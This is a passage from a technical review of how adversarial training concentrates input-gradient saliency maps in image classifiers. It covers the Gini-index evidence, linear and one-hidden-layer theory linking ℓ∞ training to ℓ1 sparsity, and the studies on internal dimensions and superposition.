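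The TinyImageNet results fit the conjecture but not a simpler rule that the gap grows with the number of pixels. TinyImageNet images have four times as many pixels as those in CIFAR-100, yet the gap is smaller by all five methods. They are also shrunken ImageNet photographs, so the conjecture implies a small gap. Network design could contribute too. ResNets built for ImageNet usually reduce the image fourfold in each direction in their first few layers, while versions for 32 × 32 images usually do not, which could change how the gradient is distributed across neighbouring pixels. Training one design on ImageNet-100 at several resolutions would help to separate these possibilities.

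Adversarial training reduces a network's sensitivity to important pixels, but it reduces sensitivity to unimportant ones proportionately more. A robust network can therefore have a higher Gini index than a standard one while reacting less strongly to its most important pixels. When Chen and colleagues covered the highest-scoring regions of ImageNet-100 images, the squared gradient entries in those regions added up to about 166 for the standard network and 1.1 for the robust one.

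### Other budgets and other networks

A small perturbation budget seems to produce much of the effect. On CIFAR-10, the robust network of Chalasani and colleagues, with a budget of 1/255, gained 0.081 in the Gini index of integrated gradients. The one that Chen and colleagues measured, with a budget of 8/255, gained 0.104, about 1.3 times as much with eight times the budget. The comparison is rough because the networks differ in design.

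*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) shows something similar for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet at several ℓ∞ budgets. The input-gradient maps appear by eye to approach a sparse map as the budget shrinks, but the network trained without a budget has a noisy map. If that is right, concentration does not simply rise from zero as the budget grows.

All the Gini indices so far come from networks trained against ℓ∞ changes, and they may not carry over to ℓ2 training. An ℓ2 attacker mostly leaves weak features alone, so ℓ2 training affects those features differently. The tabular results for both datasets come from logistic regression, and a deep network trained on tabular data might behave differently.

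The evidence is weaker and more mixed for transformers, which split an image into patches and relate the patches to one another. Bok and colleagues compared standard CLIP with two robust versions, TeCoA and FARE, all using the same vision transformer with patches of 14 × 14 pixels. Both robust versions continue training CLIP on attacked images. TeCoA uses text labels to guide this training, while FARE keeps the representation of each attacked image close to the one that the original CLIP gives the unaltered image. Each was trained with an attack budget of 2/255 or 4/255.

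| Network | Budget | Average Gini index |
|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP | none | 0.234 |
| TeCoA | 2/255 | 0.236 |
| TeCoA | 4/255 | 0.247 |
| FARE | 2/255 | 0.252 |
| FARE | 4/255 | 0.266 |

These values are averages over the four people whose brain activity is used in the maps. The larger budget gave the higher index for both methods and all four people, which is consistent with a real effect. But at full resolution this barely counts as a replication, because the largest difference from standard CLIP is about 0.03, and for one person the weaker TeCoA network was slightly less concentrated than standard CLIP.

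The difference is clearer on the coarser, pooled maps, whether Bok and colleagues kept the largest score in each cell or the average. On ImageNet-100, by contrast, the gap in the Gini index of the input gradient shrinks from 0.389 when measured across pixels to 0.237 across blocks.

The two results are easier to reconcile because the covering patches were wide. Bok and colleagues also computed a score only at every third pixel in each direction. Such a map can show whether a network depends on one part of the picture more than another, but not whether it depends on one pixel more than on its neighbour. The robust versions of CLIP differ at the coarser scale. The scores also concern a match with brain activity, not a classification decision, and each network had its own predictor.

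Adversarial training seems to have moved importance to different parts of the image, as well as changing how unequally it is spread. Bok and colleagues compared maps from standard CLIP and its robust versions by taking the top 20% of pixels in each map and dividing the number in both sets by the number in either. This overlap averaged 0.23 to 0.31, where random choices would give about 0.11 and identical maps 1. The robust versions therefore did not simply keep the strongest regions of the standard map and drop the weak ones.

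Yin and colleagues found a smaller attribution span in adversarially trained networks, which also suggests that these networks are more concentrated. But attribution span measures the extent of regions rather than the inequality among individual pixels, so it adds little to the Gini comparisons.

Studies still disagree about where the important pixels are. Santos, Zanchettin and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial training and attribution methods enable evaluation of robustness and interpretability*, outlined the object by hand in 1,200 photographs and calculated the ratio of average attribution inside the outline to average attribution outside it. The ratio was higher for the network trained with PGD than for the standard one under five of six attribution methods. The exception was guided backpropagation, which keeps only positive contributions. Most of the difference came from lower scores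 on the background.

Moayeri and colleagues had earlier reported that adversarially trained networks are more sensitive to the background than standard ones. Santos and colleagues note that the experimental conditions were quite different and object that the earlier results lacked estimates of uncertainty. Neither finding settles the question of concentration. If an object fills half the picture and a network depends equally on every pixel of the object and not at all on the background, the Gini index is only 0.5.

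### Could something else explain the difference?

Robust networks are usually less accurate on unaltered images, and a network that has learned less might depend on fewer pixels. The CIFAR-10 results of Chalasani and colleagues make this unlikely as a general explanation. Their robust network lost 0.57% in accuracy and its index rose by 0.081. The regularised network lost nearly three times as much accuracy, but its index rose only about a quarter as much. Gong also found sparser input-gradient maps in EfficientNets, another family of image networks, after several kinds of adversarial training with little or no loss of accuracy. On ImageNet-100 the accuracy gap is much wider, at 17 percentage points, so a useful control would be a standard network whose training is stopped early, when it matches the robust network's accuracy.

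The smaller input gradients of adversarially trained networks do not seem to explain their higher Gini index. Shrinking a gradient uniformly cannot raise the index, and results from Chen and colleagues count against a tendency for smaller gradients to be more unequal. The summed gradient fell by similar amounts, to 2.4% of the standard network's on CIFAR-100 and 1.9% on ImageNet-100, but the index of the input gradient rose by 0.136 on CIFAR-100 and 0.389 on ImageNet-100.

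The distillation method of Chen and colleagues, which trains a robust network while aligning its input gradients with a standard network's, serves as a control for both accuracy and gradient size. At its strongest setting on ImageNet-100, the aligned network and the ordinary robust network were almost equal in every respect except concentration:

| Network | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, attacked | Summed gradient, relative to standard | Gini index of the input gradient |
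|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 87.32% | 0% | 100% | 0.544 |
| Robust | 70.74% | 33.28% | 1.94% | 0.933 |
| Robust, aligned | 72.18% | 31.20% | 2.00% | 0.694 |

A network can therefore have lower accuracy, smaller gradients and nearly the same robustness without being as concentrated as the ordinary robust one. Alignment removed about three-fifths of the gap between the robust and standard networks, though it also lowered attacked accuracy by two points. The remaining 0.15 could still be a by-product of lower accuracy, smaller gradients or robustness, because no network in the comparison is robust and has an index as low as the standard network's.

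**Gradient noise** is harder to dismiss. If two networks depend on the same few pixels, but one also has a small, erratic gradient at every other pixel, that network's map will look much less concentrated. The absolute values of independent random numbers from a bell curve have an expected Gini index of √2 − 1, or about 0.41. The standard networks' input gradients, at 0.50 to 0.54, are not far above that.

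Santos and colleagues found that two networks trained with different kinds of adversarial training ranked the pixels of an image more similarly than two standard networks trained with different optimisers did. This fits this account, since standard networks would disagree if their gradients contained a large erratic part that changes from one training run to the next. They could equally disagree because they pick up different real patterns.

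Integrated gradients with the usual baseline of zero differ from input × gradient only in averaging the gradient along the path, which should remove noise. In Chen and colleagues' data, this averaging reduced the gap in concentration between the robust and the standard network from 0.121 to 0.061 on CIFAR-100 and from 0.078 to 0.041 on TinyImageNet, but only from 0.337 to 0.303 on ImageNet-100. Noise may therefore account for around half of the gap on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, but very little of it on ImageNet-100.

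SmoothGrad also averages gradients, but its results do not support the idea that the standard network is just as concentrated once noise is removed. Compared with the plain input gradient, it widened the gap in concentration between the two networks on all three small-image datasets and left it almost unchanged on ImageNet-100. The test is imperfect, because how well SmoothGrad removes noise depends on how many copies of the input it uses and how much it alters them.

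Whether noise is a rival explanation depends on what is being claimed. The erratic entries are part of the standard network's real response to very small changes, and an attacker can add up their effects. Removing them is therefore a real gain in concentration if the claim is about sensitivity at one input, but it may not be if the claim is about which pixels a network needs to recognise a bird. Concentration is also a different property of a map from stability, and *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) measures the two separately.

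Integrated gradients assign zero to black pixels in both the robust and the standard network, so these zeros alone cannot make one more concentrated than the other. The input gradient, which has no baseline, shows a larger gap in concentration than integrated gradients do on all four datasets. Chalasani and colleagues differentiated the probability of the correct class and Chen and colleagues differentiated its score, and both found that the robust networks were more concentrated.

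The agreement among the five methods is weaker evidence than 20 comparisons out of 20 suggests, because all five start from the input gradient. If that gradient misrepresents how a network responds to larger changes, all five can be wrong at once. DeepSHAP, which uses finite differences from a baseline, also showed a gain on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Of the methods covered here, only the occlusion test of Bok and colleagues removes parts of the image and measures the effect on the output, and it found by far the smallest difference between pixels. It also used a different network, task and resolution, so it is unclear how much of that result is due to the method. Running the same kind of test on the ImageNet-100 pair, with much smaller patches, would show whether the jump from 0.54 to 0.93 also appears when concentration is measured without gradients.

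## Why would adversarial training concentrate sensitivity?

For a linear model, the worst change permitted under an ℓ∞ budget has an exact formula. This change lowers the model's score for the correct class in proportion to the sum of the absolute weights, so training against it favours models with many weights at or near zero. The same argument holds only approximately for deep networks, and the most relevant theorem covers networks with a single hidden layer.

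### The worst change to a linear model

In logistic regression with classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, the score is w·x, the weighted sum of the inputs. The margin, y(w·x), is positive when the model classifies the input correctly. The logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−margin)), falls as the margin grows, so an attacker tries to make the margin as small as possible.

A change δ adds y(w·δ) to the margin, which is the sum of the terms $y w_i \delta_i$. If every $|\delta_i|$ is at most ε, the lowest value each term can take is $-\epsilon |w_i|$. Adding these up gives

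$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; y \, w \cdot (x + \delta) = y (w \cdot x) - \epsilon \|w\|_1 .$$

Adversarial training of this model is ordinary training on the loss $\log(1 + \exp(-y(w \cdot x) + \epsilon \|w\|_1))$, so it doesn't require searching for an attack.

An attacker whose budget is measured in another norm lowers the margin by ε times the dual norm of the weights, which is the largest value of w·δ over all δ of size at most 1 in the attacker's norm. The dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, and ℓ2 is its own dual, so an ℓ2 attacker lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₂.

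The two norms treat small weights very differently. For one example, a step of gradient descent on the ℓ∞ version moves $w_i$ by an amount proportional to

$$g' \, \big( y x_i - \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(w_i) \big),$$

where g′ is the slope of the loss, a number between 0 and 1. The first term is the pull of the data. The second pulls the weight towards zero, and its strength does not depend on the size of the weight. If w = (1, 0.01), both weights feel the same pull, and the second reaches zero unless the data pull harder the other way. Under an ℓ2 budget the second term becomes $\epsilon w_i / \|w\|_2$, which is about ε for the first weight and 0.01ε for the second. This pull fades as the weight shrinks, so even slight evidence from the data keeps the weight away from zero.

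ℓ1 regularisation also pulls every weight towards zero with constant strength, but it adds λ‖w‖₁ outside the loss. In adversarial training the norm is inside, and the factor g′ multiplies the pull. Examples that the model classifies with a comfortable margin hardly contribute, while misclassified ones contribute a lot.

The difference is largest when some w classifies every training example correctly even under attack. Doubling w then doubles every worst-case margin and lowers the loss. Without a penalty outside the loss, the weights can therefore grow without limit, and adversarial training restricts only their relative sizes, which the Gini index measures.

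### One strong feature and many weak ones

A constant pull towards zero matters most when a model adds up many weak features. Suppose that for inputs with y = +1, one strong feature has mean 1 and each of 100 weak features has mean 0.1, and that a model gives all of them a weight of 1. On average, the weak features contribute 10 to the score and the strong one contributes 1. An attacker with ε = 0.2 can shift the mean of each weak feature from 0.1 to −0.1, which changes their total contribution to −10, and the mean of the strong feature from 1 to 0.8. The average score drops from 11 to −9.2, whereas a model that used only the strong feature would still average 0.8, which has the correct sign.

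The example follows one in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018), which includes noise. In that version, the strong feature equals the label with probability p, say 95%, and otherwise has the wrong sign. Each weak feature has variance 1. With 100 weak features of mean 0.1, the noise in their sum is as large as the signal, so the sum has the right sign only about 84% of the time. With 1,600 such features, the sum almost always has the right sign, so a standard model does best by relying on them.

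Tsipras and colleagues proved that accuracy and robustness conflict in this setting. If ε is at least twice the mean of the weak features and p is 95%, any classifier that is right on 99% of unaltered inputs is right on at most 19% of attacked ones. They also showed that, with enough weak features and p at most 97.5%, standard training gives a linear support vector machine more than 99% accuracy on unaltered inputs and less than 1% under attack. Under the same conditions, adversarial training gives it an accuracy of p on both, the same as the strong feature alone, for any ε below 1.

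Linear classifiers for MNIST digits behaved similarly in their experiments. The standard classifier gave weight even to pixels weakly correlated with the label, while the robust one gave none to pixels below a certain correlation. A standard classifier trained only on the well-correlated pixels was also robust, so in this case concentration produced robustness without adversarial training.

Two later works dispute the conflict between accuracy and robustness. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) argues that the attack does not produce proper adversarial examples by the paper's definition. It uses a version with one strong feature, which is right 90% of the time, and one weak feature, which has mean 3 under the label +1 and −3 under the label −1. Lowering the weak feature by 6 turns an input (−1, 3) labelled +1 into (−1, −3). That point is about 600 million times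 more likely under the label −1 than under +1, so a classifier that changes its answer there is not making a mistake.

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that the conflict between accuracy and robustness is not intrinsic to image classification, partly because images of different classes are rarely close together in the test sets it examined. A weak feature still loses its value to a linear model under attack, whether or not the attack changes the correct label. But if an accurate and robust classifier of photographs exists, it may combine weak features in ways that a linear model cannot, and it would not have to drop them.

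### How the weights move during training

Chalasani et al. analyse how a single training step changes the weights, rather than solving for the final weights. Their theorem covers one-layer models whose loss is a non-decreasing, convex function of −y(w·x), such as logistic regression. They first shift each feature so that its means in the two classes are equal and opposite. The strength of feature i is then $a_i = \mathbb{E}[y x_i]$, which is positive if the feature tends to be high when y = +1.

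The theorem also assumes that the feature is independent of all the others once the label is known. If its weight is zero, the expected step is $\overline{g'} a_i$, where $\overline{g'}$ is the average slope of the loss under attack, so the weight starts to grow in the direction that helps. If the weight is not zero,

$$\mathrm{sign}(w_i) \, \mathbb{E}[\Delta w_i] \;\le\; \overline{g'} \, \big( \mathrm{sign}(w_i) \, a_i - \epsilon \big).$$

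The left side is positive when the weight moves away from zero and negative when it shrinks. With ε = 0.2, a weak feature of strength 0.1 and a positive weight has a bound of $-0.1\,\overline{g'}$, so its weight must shrink on average. If the weight has the wrong sign, the bound is $-0.3\,\overline{g'}$ and the weight shrinks faster. A strong feature of strength 1 has a bound of $+0.8\,\overline{g'}$, so its weight can grow but does not have to. In standard training ε is zero, and the weak feature's bound is positive.

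The proof relies on the fact that when a feature supports the correct label unusually strongly, the margin is larger and the slope g′ is smaller. The two factors in the update therefore tend to move in opposite directions, so the average of their product cannot exceed the product of their averages.

Two things limit what this argument implies for real models. The first is that the weak weights need not settle at exactly zero. An attacker can't exploit a weight of zero, so the next training step moves it away from zero and later steps push it back. The weight can therefore hover within about one training step of zero. By the formula for integrated gradients in one-layer models, features with such weights still get very small attributions.

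The second limit is the assumption that features are independent, which fits neighbouring pixels poorly. Chalasani and colleagues allow for groups of dependent features, provided each group is independent of the remaining features. The bound then applies to an average over the group in which larger weights count for more, so individual weights can grow while the average shrinks. In a photograph the only such group may be the entire image, in which case the theorem does not predict which pixels' weights will shrink. The multi-class version covers only a single independent feature.

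### Linear regression and the Lasso

In regression, the final solution is easier to analyse. Let r be the error of a linear prediction θ·x on one example. An attacker can push the prediction a further ε‖θ‖₁ away from the correct value, so the worst squared error is $(|r| + \epsilon \|\theta\|_1)^2$. Xing, Song and Cheng (2021), in *On the Generalization Properties of Adversarial Training*, average this over inputs and noise that both follow bell curves. If the true weights are θ₀, the features have covariance matrix Σ and the noise has variance σ², the adversarial risk is

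$$R(\theta) = s^2 + 2\epsilon \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}} \, s \, \|\theta\|_1 + \epsilon^2 \|\theta\|_1^2, \qquad s^2 = (\theta - \theta_0)^{\top} \Sigma (\theta - \theta_0) + \sigma^2 .$$

Here s² is the ordinary expected squared error, and $s\sqrt{2/\pi}$ is the expected absolute error. Under an ℓ2 budget, ‖θ‖₂ replaces ‖θ‖₁ in the formula.

If the features are independent with variance 1, setting the derivative to zero shows how differently the two budgets act. An ℓ2 budget multiplies all the true weights by one common factor, which leaves the Gini index of the weights unchanged. An ℓ∞ budget subtracts the same amount from the size of every weight and sets those smaller than this amount to zero. With true weights (1, 0.1), noise of variance 1 and ε = 0.2:

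| Training | Weight of the first feature | Weight of the second feature |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 | 0.1 |
| ℓ2 budget | 0.83 | 0.083 |
| ℓ∞ budget | 0.83 | 0 |

For other covariances, Xing and colleagues show that the ℓ2 solution has the form $(\Sigma + \kappa I)^{-1} \Sigma \theta_0$ for some number κ. This shrinks the weights of low-variance features more than those of high-variance features, so an ℓ2 budget can raise concentration somewhat. But it does not generally set weights to zero. Even if most of the true weights are zero, the solution may have no zero weights unless the features that matter are uncorrelated with the rest.

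The ℓ∞ solution resembles the Lasso, which is linear regression with an ℓ1 penalty on the weights. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) compares the two on data from 442 diabetes patients, with ten variables each. The weights followed almost indistinguishable paths as the adversarial budget and the Lasso penalty were varied. The paper also proves that the two methods can be equivalent when there are fewer features than examples, if the budget is suitable and the features are distributed symmetrically around zero.

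In general, adversarial training and the Lasso are not the same. The middle term of the adversarial risk multiplies the ℓ1 norm by the typical error s, so the pull towards zero is stronger when the data are noisier. A Lasso user has to adjust the penalty to the noise level, but Ribeiro and colleagues show that the adversarial budget does not need this adjustment. Xing and his co-authors point out that the penalties also have different purposes. The Lasso penalty compensates for a lack of data, so it usually shrinks to zero as the dataset grows. The adversarial penalty stays, so a weak feature can keep a weight of zero even if it is useful and the data are unlimited.

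When there are more features than training examples, which is closer to the case of a large network, many sets of weights fit the data perfectly. Standard gradient descent that starts from zero finds the set with the smallest ℓ2 norm, which generally uses every feature. Ribeiro and his co-authors proved that for every ℓ∞ budget between zero and a computable threshold, the best robust solution is the perfect fit with the smallest ℓ1 norm. That solution typically has no more non-zero weights than there are training examples. *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) notes that the Lasso, by contrast, approaches this solution only as its penalty goes to zero.

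In this setting, a tiny budget can therefore turn a dense solution into a sparse one, and increasing the budget up to the threshold has no further effect. This may be the linear counterpart of the CIFAR-10 comparison, in which a budget of 1/255 produced most of the concentration seen at 8/255. However, the theorem describes the exact minimum, which training may not reach if it stops early.

### From weights to input gradients

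A deep network has no single weight for each input, but near one input x its loss is roughly linear in small changes. The derivation for linear models then gives

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \;\approx\; L(\theta, x, y) + \epsilon \, \| \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y) \|_1 .$$

Adversarial training roughly penalises the ℓ1 norm of the input gradient. This approximation is good only if the gradient stays about the same across all perturbations within the budget.

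The gradient becomes concentrated because the network has to keep the classes apart while reducing this penalty. If it only had to reduce the penalty, it could shrink all the entries of its gradient equally, which would not concentrate it. Suppose a linear score has to rise by 1 between two inputs that differ by 2 in one pixel and by 0.2 in another. The gradient that achieves this with the smallest ℓ1 norm is (0.5, 0), whereas the one with the smallest ℓ2 norm is (0.495, 0.0495).

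If the inputs differ by 1 in both pixels, the gradients (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) have the same ℓ1 norm, so under that norm a slight advantage of one pixel over the other is enough to put the whole gradient on it. The ℓ2 norm is smaller for the second gradient, which is split between the pixels. Neighbouring pixels in a large photograph are nearly interchangeable in this way. That could explain why so much of the extra concentration on ImageNet-100 was between single pixels and their neighbours, but this is a conjecture from the linear case.

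### A theorem for networks with one hidden layer

In *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, Lunk and colleagues make part of this argument rigorous. They consider two classes, labelled 0 and 1, and a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, each of which outputs a weighted sum of the inputs if it is positive and zero otherwise. Their training objective has three parts:

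- the average loss on unaltered examples;
- the average amount by which the worst permitted change can move the score towards the wrong class;
- weight decay, which is λ times half the sum of the squared weights.

The first two parts add up to exactly the adversarial loss if the loss is the absolute difference between score and label and the scores lie between 0 and 1. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy, the multi-class form of the logistic loss, and with that loss the objective is closely related to adversarial training.

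The theorem describes a limit in which the number of examples n and the number of hidden units m grow, while ε and λ shrink to zero at the same rate, so that λ/ε approaches a positive constant α. Along a subsequence, the trained networks then converge to a function f with two properties. It has the lowest possible expected loss, and among all functions with that loss it minimises

$$\int \| \nabla f(x) \|_1 \, d\mu(x) + \alpha \, [f]_{\mathcal{B}} .$$

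The first term is the average ℓ1 norm of the input gradient over the data distribution μ. The second, the Barron semi-norm, is the smallest weight-decay penalty among networks of this kind, possibly infinitely wide, that represent f. For a linear score with weights w, the sum reduces to ‖w‖₁ + α‖w‖₂, and penalising ‖w‖₁ tends to set some weights to zero.

When the budget ε is positive, it sets the strength of the gradient penalty. As ε approaches zero, it drops out of the result, but the penalty still determines which of the equally accurate functions is chosen. If ε is zero from the start, there is no gradient penalty and so no rule for choosing among them.

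In their proof, Lunk and colleagues divide the objective by ε. This multiplies any excess loss by 1/ε, which grows without bound as ε shrinks, so only functions with the lowest loss can be minimisers in the limit. The gradient term and the weight decay remain at a normal size and determine which of these functions minimise the objective. The division also magnifies the errors from having finitely many examples and hidden units, so ε must shrink slowly enough for these to vanish. They then use Gamma-convergence, a technique for showing that the minimisers of a sequence of problems approach the minimiser of a limiting one. It requires a lower bound on the limiting objective, networks that attain that bound, and a guarantee that the trained networks do not diverge, which weight decay provides.

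The convergence may be slow. One permitted choice is m = n and $\epsilon = \lambda = n^{-1/3}$. The sampling condition then requires $\log^{3/2}(n) / n^{1/6}$ to go to zero, but with a million examples this quantity is still about 5.

The theorem also leaves fewer functions to choose from than its statement suggests. It assumes that data can occur everywhere in the input region, and cross-entropy is strictly convex in the score, so only one function attains the lowest expected loss, however dense its gradient. With absolute-difference loss, functions can tie at inputs where both classes are equally likely. For networks trained with cross-entropy, an explanation of concentration has to involve budgets above zero, where a smaller gradient norm can outweigh some loss of fit, and the theorem does not cover that case.

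### What the experiments add

Lunk and colleagues used points in a plane to illustrate how the training method affects the choice among equally accurate classifiers. In a central square, both labels were equally likely, so the data did not determine where the boundary between the classes should run. Standard training produced a very irregular boundary there. Adversarial training with an ℓ∞ budget produced a boundary with stretches parallel to the axes, where the score varies with only one input. An ℓ2 budget produced a roughly diagonal boundary, where the score varies with both.

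They also trained a network with 4,096 hidden units, of the kind the theorem covers, to separate frogs from ships in CIFAR-10. The Hoyer measure, which runs from 0 for equal entries to 1 for a single non-zero entry, averaged about 0.12 for the standard model, 0.20 after adversarial training and 0.22 with their own objective. The corresponding participation ratios are about 78%, 65% and 61% of the inputs. The effect is in the predicted direction but small. For comparison, independent draws from a normal distribution would have a Hoyer measure of about 0.21.

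The most informative comparison is between budgets in different norms. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the Hoyer measure rose as the ℓ∞ budget grew. Training against ℓ2 changes also made the network more robust and reduced the ℓ1 norm of its gradients, but the Hoyer measure barely changed, falling slightly at larger budgets. Raising the weight decay also had almost no effect on the measure. Robustness in general and smaller gradients do not easily explain the rise under ℓ∞ training, since the ℓ2 networks had both. The difference between the norms is consistent with the dual-norm argument, in which only the ℓ∞ budget leads to the ℓ1 norm.

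For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the Hoyer measure also rose with the ℓ∞ budget. Lunk and colleagues report the same trend in a second measure, the share of gradient entries below a fixed threshold. This is weaker evidence, because that share rises whenever the whole gradient shrinks. In their histogram for the network with a budget of 1/255, very few entries are exactly zero, but a great many are close to it.

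### What is unproved for deep networks

No theorem here covers a network with several hidden layers trained by the usual method. The proof by Lunk and colleagues uses a function space suited to networks with one hidden layer, and they know of no equivalent for ordinary deep networks. They expect that the proof can be extended to deep residual networks, because a related space exists for those. They also expect standard adversarial training to lead to a penalty on the ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient, but think this would be hard to prove.

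Even a full extension of the theorem would not limit k90 at a given input or ensure that the same pixels stay important throughout a neighbourhood. The penalty is an average over inputs, so a network can lower it by keeping its score flat around most inputs and changing the score only near the boundary between classes. The gradient at an input near the boundary could still involve many pixels.

An ℓ1 penalty on a deep network's gradient also differs from one on its weights. Xing et al. added a small weight penalty to ℓ∞ adversarial training of a wide residual network on CIFAR-10. Accuracy rose from 50.3% to 54.3% on attacked images and from 82.9% to 84.8% on unaltered images. Adversarial training evidently did not make the weight penalty redundant, although the two largely overlap in a linear model.

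### When robust training misses the relevant directions

None of the results on minimisers establishes whether training finds them. *Robust Feature Learning for Multi-Index Models in High Dimensions* (Mousavi-Hosseini, Javanmard and Erdogdu, 2025) describes a case where training can fail to do so. In a multi-index model, the quantity to predict depends on d inputs only through k weighted sums of them, with k much smaller than d. The earlier example of dimensionality reduction without concentration, a score equal to an image's average brightness, is a multi-index model with k = 1.

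They proved that under squared loss and an ℓ2 budget, the best robust predictor needs only those k directions, provided that these directions and the target are independent of all the other directions. This is because averaging any predictor's output over the other directions gives a predictor that depends only on the k relevant ones and has no larger error under attack.

Adversarial training of the whole network may still miss the directions that the target depends on. In experiments by Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues, the target depended on a single direction in a 100-dimensional input space, and the network had 100 hidden units. Networks whose first layer started at the correct direction reached considerably lower error under attack than networks trained adversarially from a random start. Standard training also gave adversarial training a better starting point than random initialization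 did. The researchers conclude that adversarial training of all layers can fail to reduce dimension, and they recommend learning the directions with standard training and then training only the last layer against attacks.

The experiments are small, with three runs each, and the plots show error under attack, which is only indirect evidence of how many directions the networks used. The attack budget was also large enough to let an attacker shift the relevant weighted sum by a full standard deviation, which may hide the signal early in training.

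The regression example with true weights (1, 0.1) shows that the theorem does not extend to ℓ∞ budgets. The target in that example depends on one direction. The ℓ2 solution, (0.83, 0.083), lies along that direction, but the ℓ∞ solution, (0.83, 0), does not, because it gives the second feature no weight. An ℓ∞ budget can thus reduce the number of inputs a model uses but move it away from the directions that best describe the data.

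## Do robust networks also use fewer dimensions inside?

A network that responds to few inputs can still have many internal dimensions. Suppose a network sorts the brightness of one pixel into 100 equally common bands and has one internal unit for each band, which switches on only when the brightness falls in that band. The network uses one input, but its internal activity varies equally in 99 directions. Conversely, a network that begins by averaging all its pixels uses every input but has only one internal dimension.

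We therefore cannot infer from input concentration how many dimensions a robust network uses inside. The evidence on internal dimensions is mixed, partly because researchers have counted different things.

### Directions in which activity varies

Ramesh, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *The Easy Path to Robustness*, studied the penultimate layer of a ResNet-18, which summarises each image in 512 numbers just before the network scores the classes. They counted how many principal components, the directions of greatest variation, were needed to cover 95% of the variance. The count was 12 for a standard network and 143 for one trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between a network's outputs on the unaltered and the attacked image.

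That is a twelvefold increase, but it comes from a side experiment in a paper about selecting training data, with one figure for each kind of training. The standard network's low figure is also easy to explain. The centres of ten classes can differ from their common average in at most nine directions, so activity that clusters tightly by class needs only about nine components. In Ramesh and colleagues' two-dimensional maps of this layer, the classes are much less distinct in the robust network, so the additional components may largely describe differences between images of the same class.

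Ramesh and colleagues conclude that adversarial training "uses more dimensions to learn features". But features can vary along a dimension without the network using it. The last layer of a ResNet-18 computes ten class scores as weighted sums of the 512 numbers, so the scores depend on at most ten directions in the space of those numbers, however the network was trained. At least 133 of the robust network's 143 dimensions therefore cannot affect its answer.

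Counting active units can mislead in a similar way. *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs* found denser and more redundant feature maps in robust models, but a redundant unit raises the count without adding a dimension. For example, two units that always have the same value vary along a single direction.

### Superposition in a toy model

A layer can represent more internal features than it has units if the features overlap, meaning that each is a direction that shares units with others. This is called superposition, and it works well when few features are active at once. But an attacker can activate many features slightly, and the overlaps then add up just as the many small weights of a linear model do. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues suggested that this makes networks vulnerable, which implies that robust networks should have less superposition.

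In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) studied superposition with a toy model that compresses 100 inputs into 20 units and then tries to reconstruct them. They controlled superposition by changing how often each input was zero, and models with more superposition were generally easier to attack. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per unit.

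Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, asked which features adversarially trained models drop. In one experiment, the data had 30 strong features, with values up to 6, and 70 weak ones, with values up to 0.2. The adversarially trained model dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels tested. The standard model dropped no features at the two highest sparsity levels.

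The result is clean partly because of how Elimadi built the data. The attack budget was roughly 1, which is a tenth of the average input's Euclidean length and five times the largest value a weak feature can take, so an attack can easily hide a weak feature. Elimadi also chose a range of sparsity in which the two kinds of training give different results. Both models drop most features when inputs are zero less often than in that range, and both keep all features when inputs are almost always zero.

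In this toy model, every internal feature is also an input, so dropping one reduces the number of both. This follows from the model's design and need not hold in an image network, where an internal feature may combine thousands of pixels.

### Internal features in image networks

Nobody knows the true list of a real network's internal features, so researchers estimate it with a sparse autoencoder. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) recorded how strongly each of the autoencoder's units responded over many inputs and computed each unit's share of the total. They then calculated the entropy-based count, exp(H), from these shares. A thousand recognisable features may amount to only 50 effective ones if most are rarely active.

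Adversarial training sometimes increased the feature count. For small networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the count as much as doubled when there were two classes but fell by up to 60% when there were ten. The effect also depended on network size. Single-layer networks with 8 units lost features on every task, while those with 512 units gained them even with ten classes. Bereska and colleagues conclude that adversarial training leads networks with spare capacity to add features for defense and networks without it to prune them.

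In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features, the middle layers changed little and the deepest layers had up to four times as many. The increase disappeared when the network had a quarter of its usual width. The increase in the deep layers agrees with the rise from 12 to 143 components found in the same network design by a method that needs no autoencoder.

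The spare-capacity account fits most of these results, but not all. With three classes, the feature count often rose under a small attack budget but fell below its starting value under a larger one. Some networks also had fewer features for two classes than for three. Bereska and colleagues don't explain either pattern. They advise comparing counts only between networks analysed with the same autoencoder settings.

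Gorton and Lewis reached a different conclusion about networks trained on ImageNet. They compared a standard ResNet-18 with three trained against increasingly large ℓ2 changes to the input. The autoencoder could use 8, 16 or 32 active units per reconstruction. The more robust the network was, the more accurately the autoencoder reconstructed its activity. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, because an autoencoder does worse when it has more overlapping features to separate, and they could think of no other explanation.

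If most of the variation lies in a few strong directions, a few units can capture it, even if many weak features overlap in the other directions. A lower error therefore shows that the activity is easier to compress, which could happen without any change in the number of features.

The two studies appear to disagree about whether adversarial training increases or reduces superposition in the deeper layers of a ResNet-18. The capacity account could reconcile them, because ImageNet has a thousand classes and would leave a network of the same size with less spare capacity. Nobody has tested this by applying both methods to the same networks. The networks may also have differed in size, since the layer widths that Gorton and Lewis give, from 256 to 2,048, are those of a ResNet-50.

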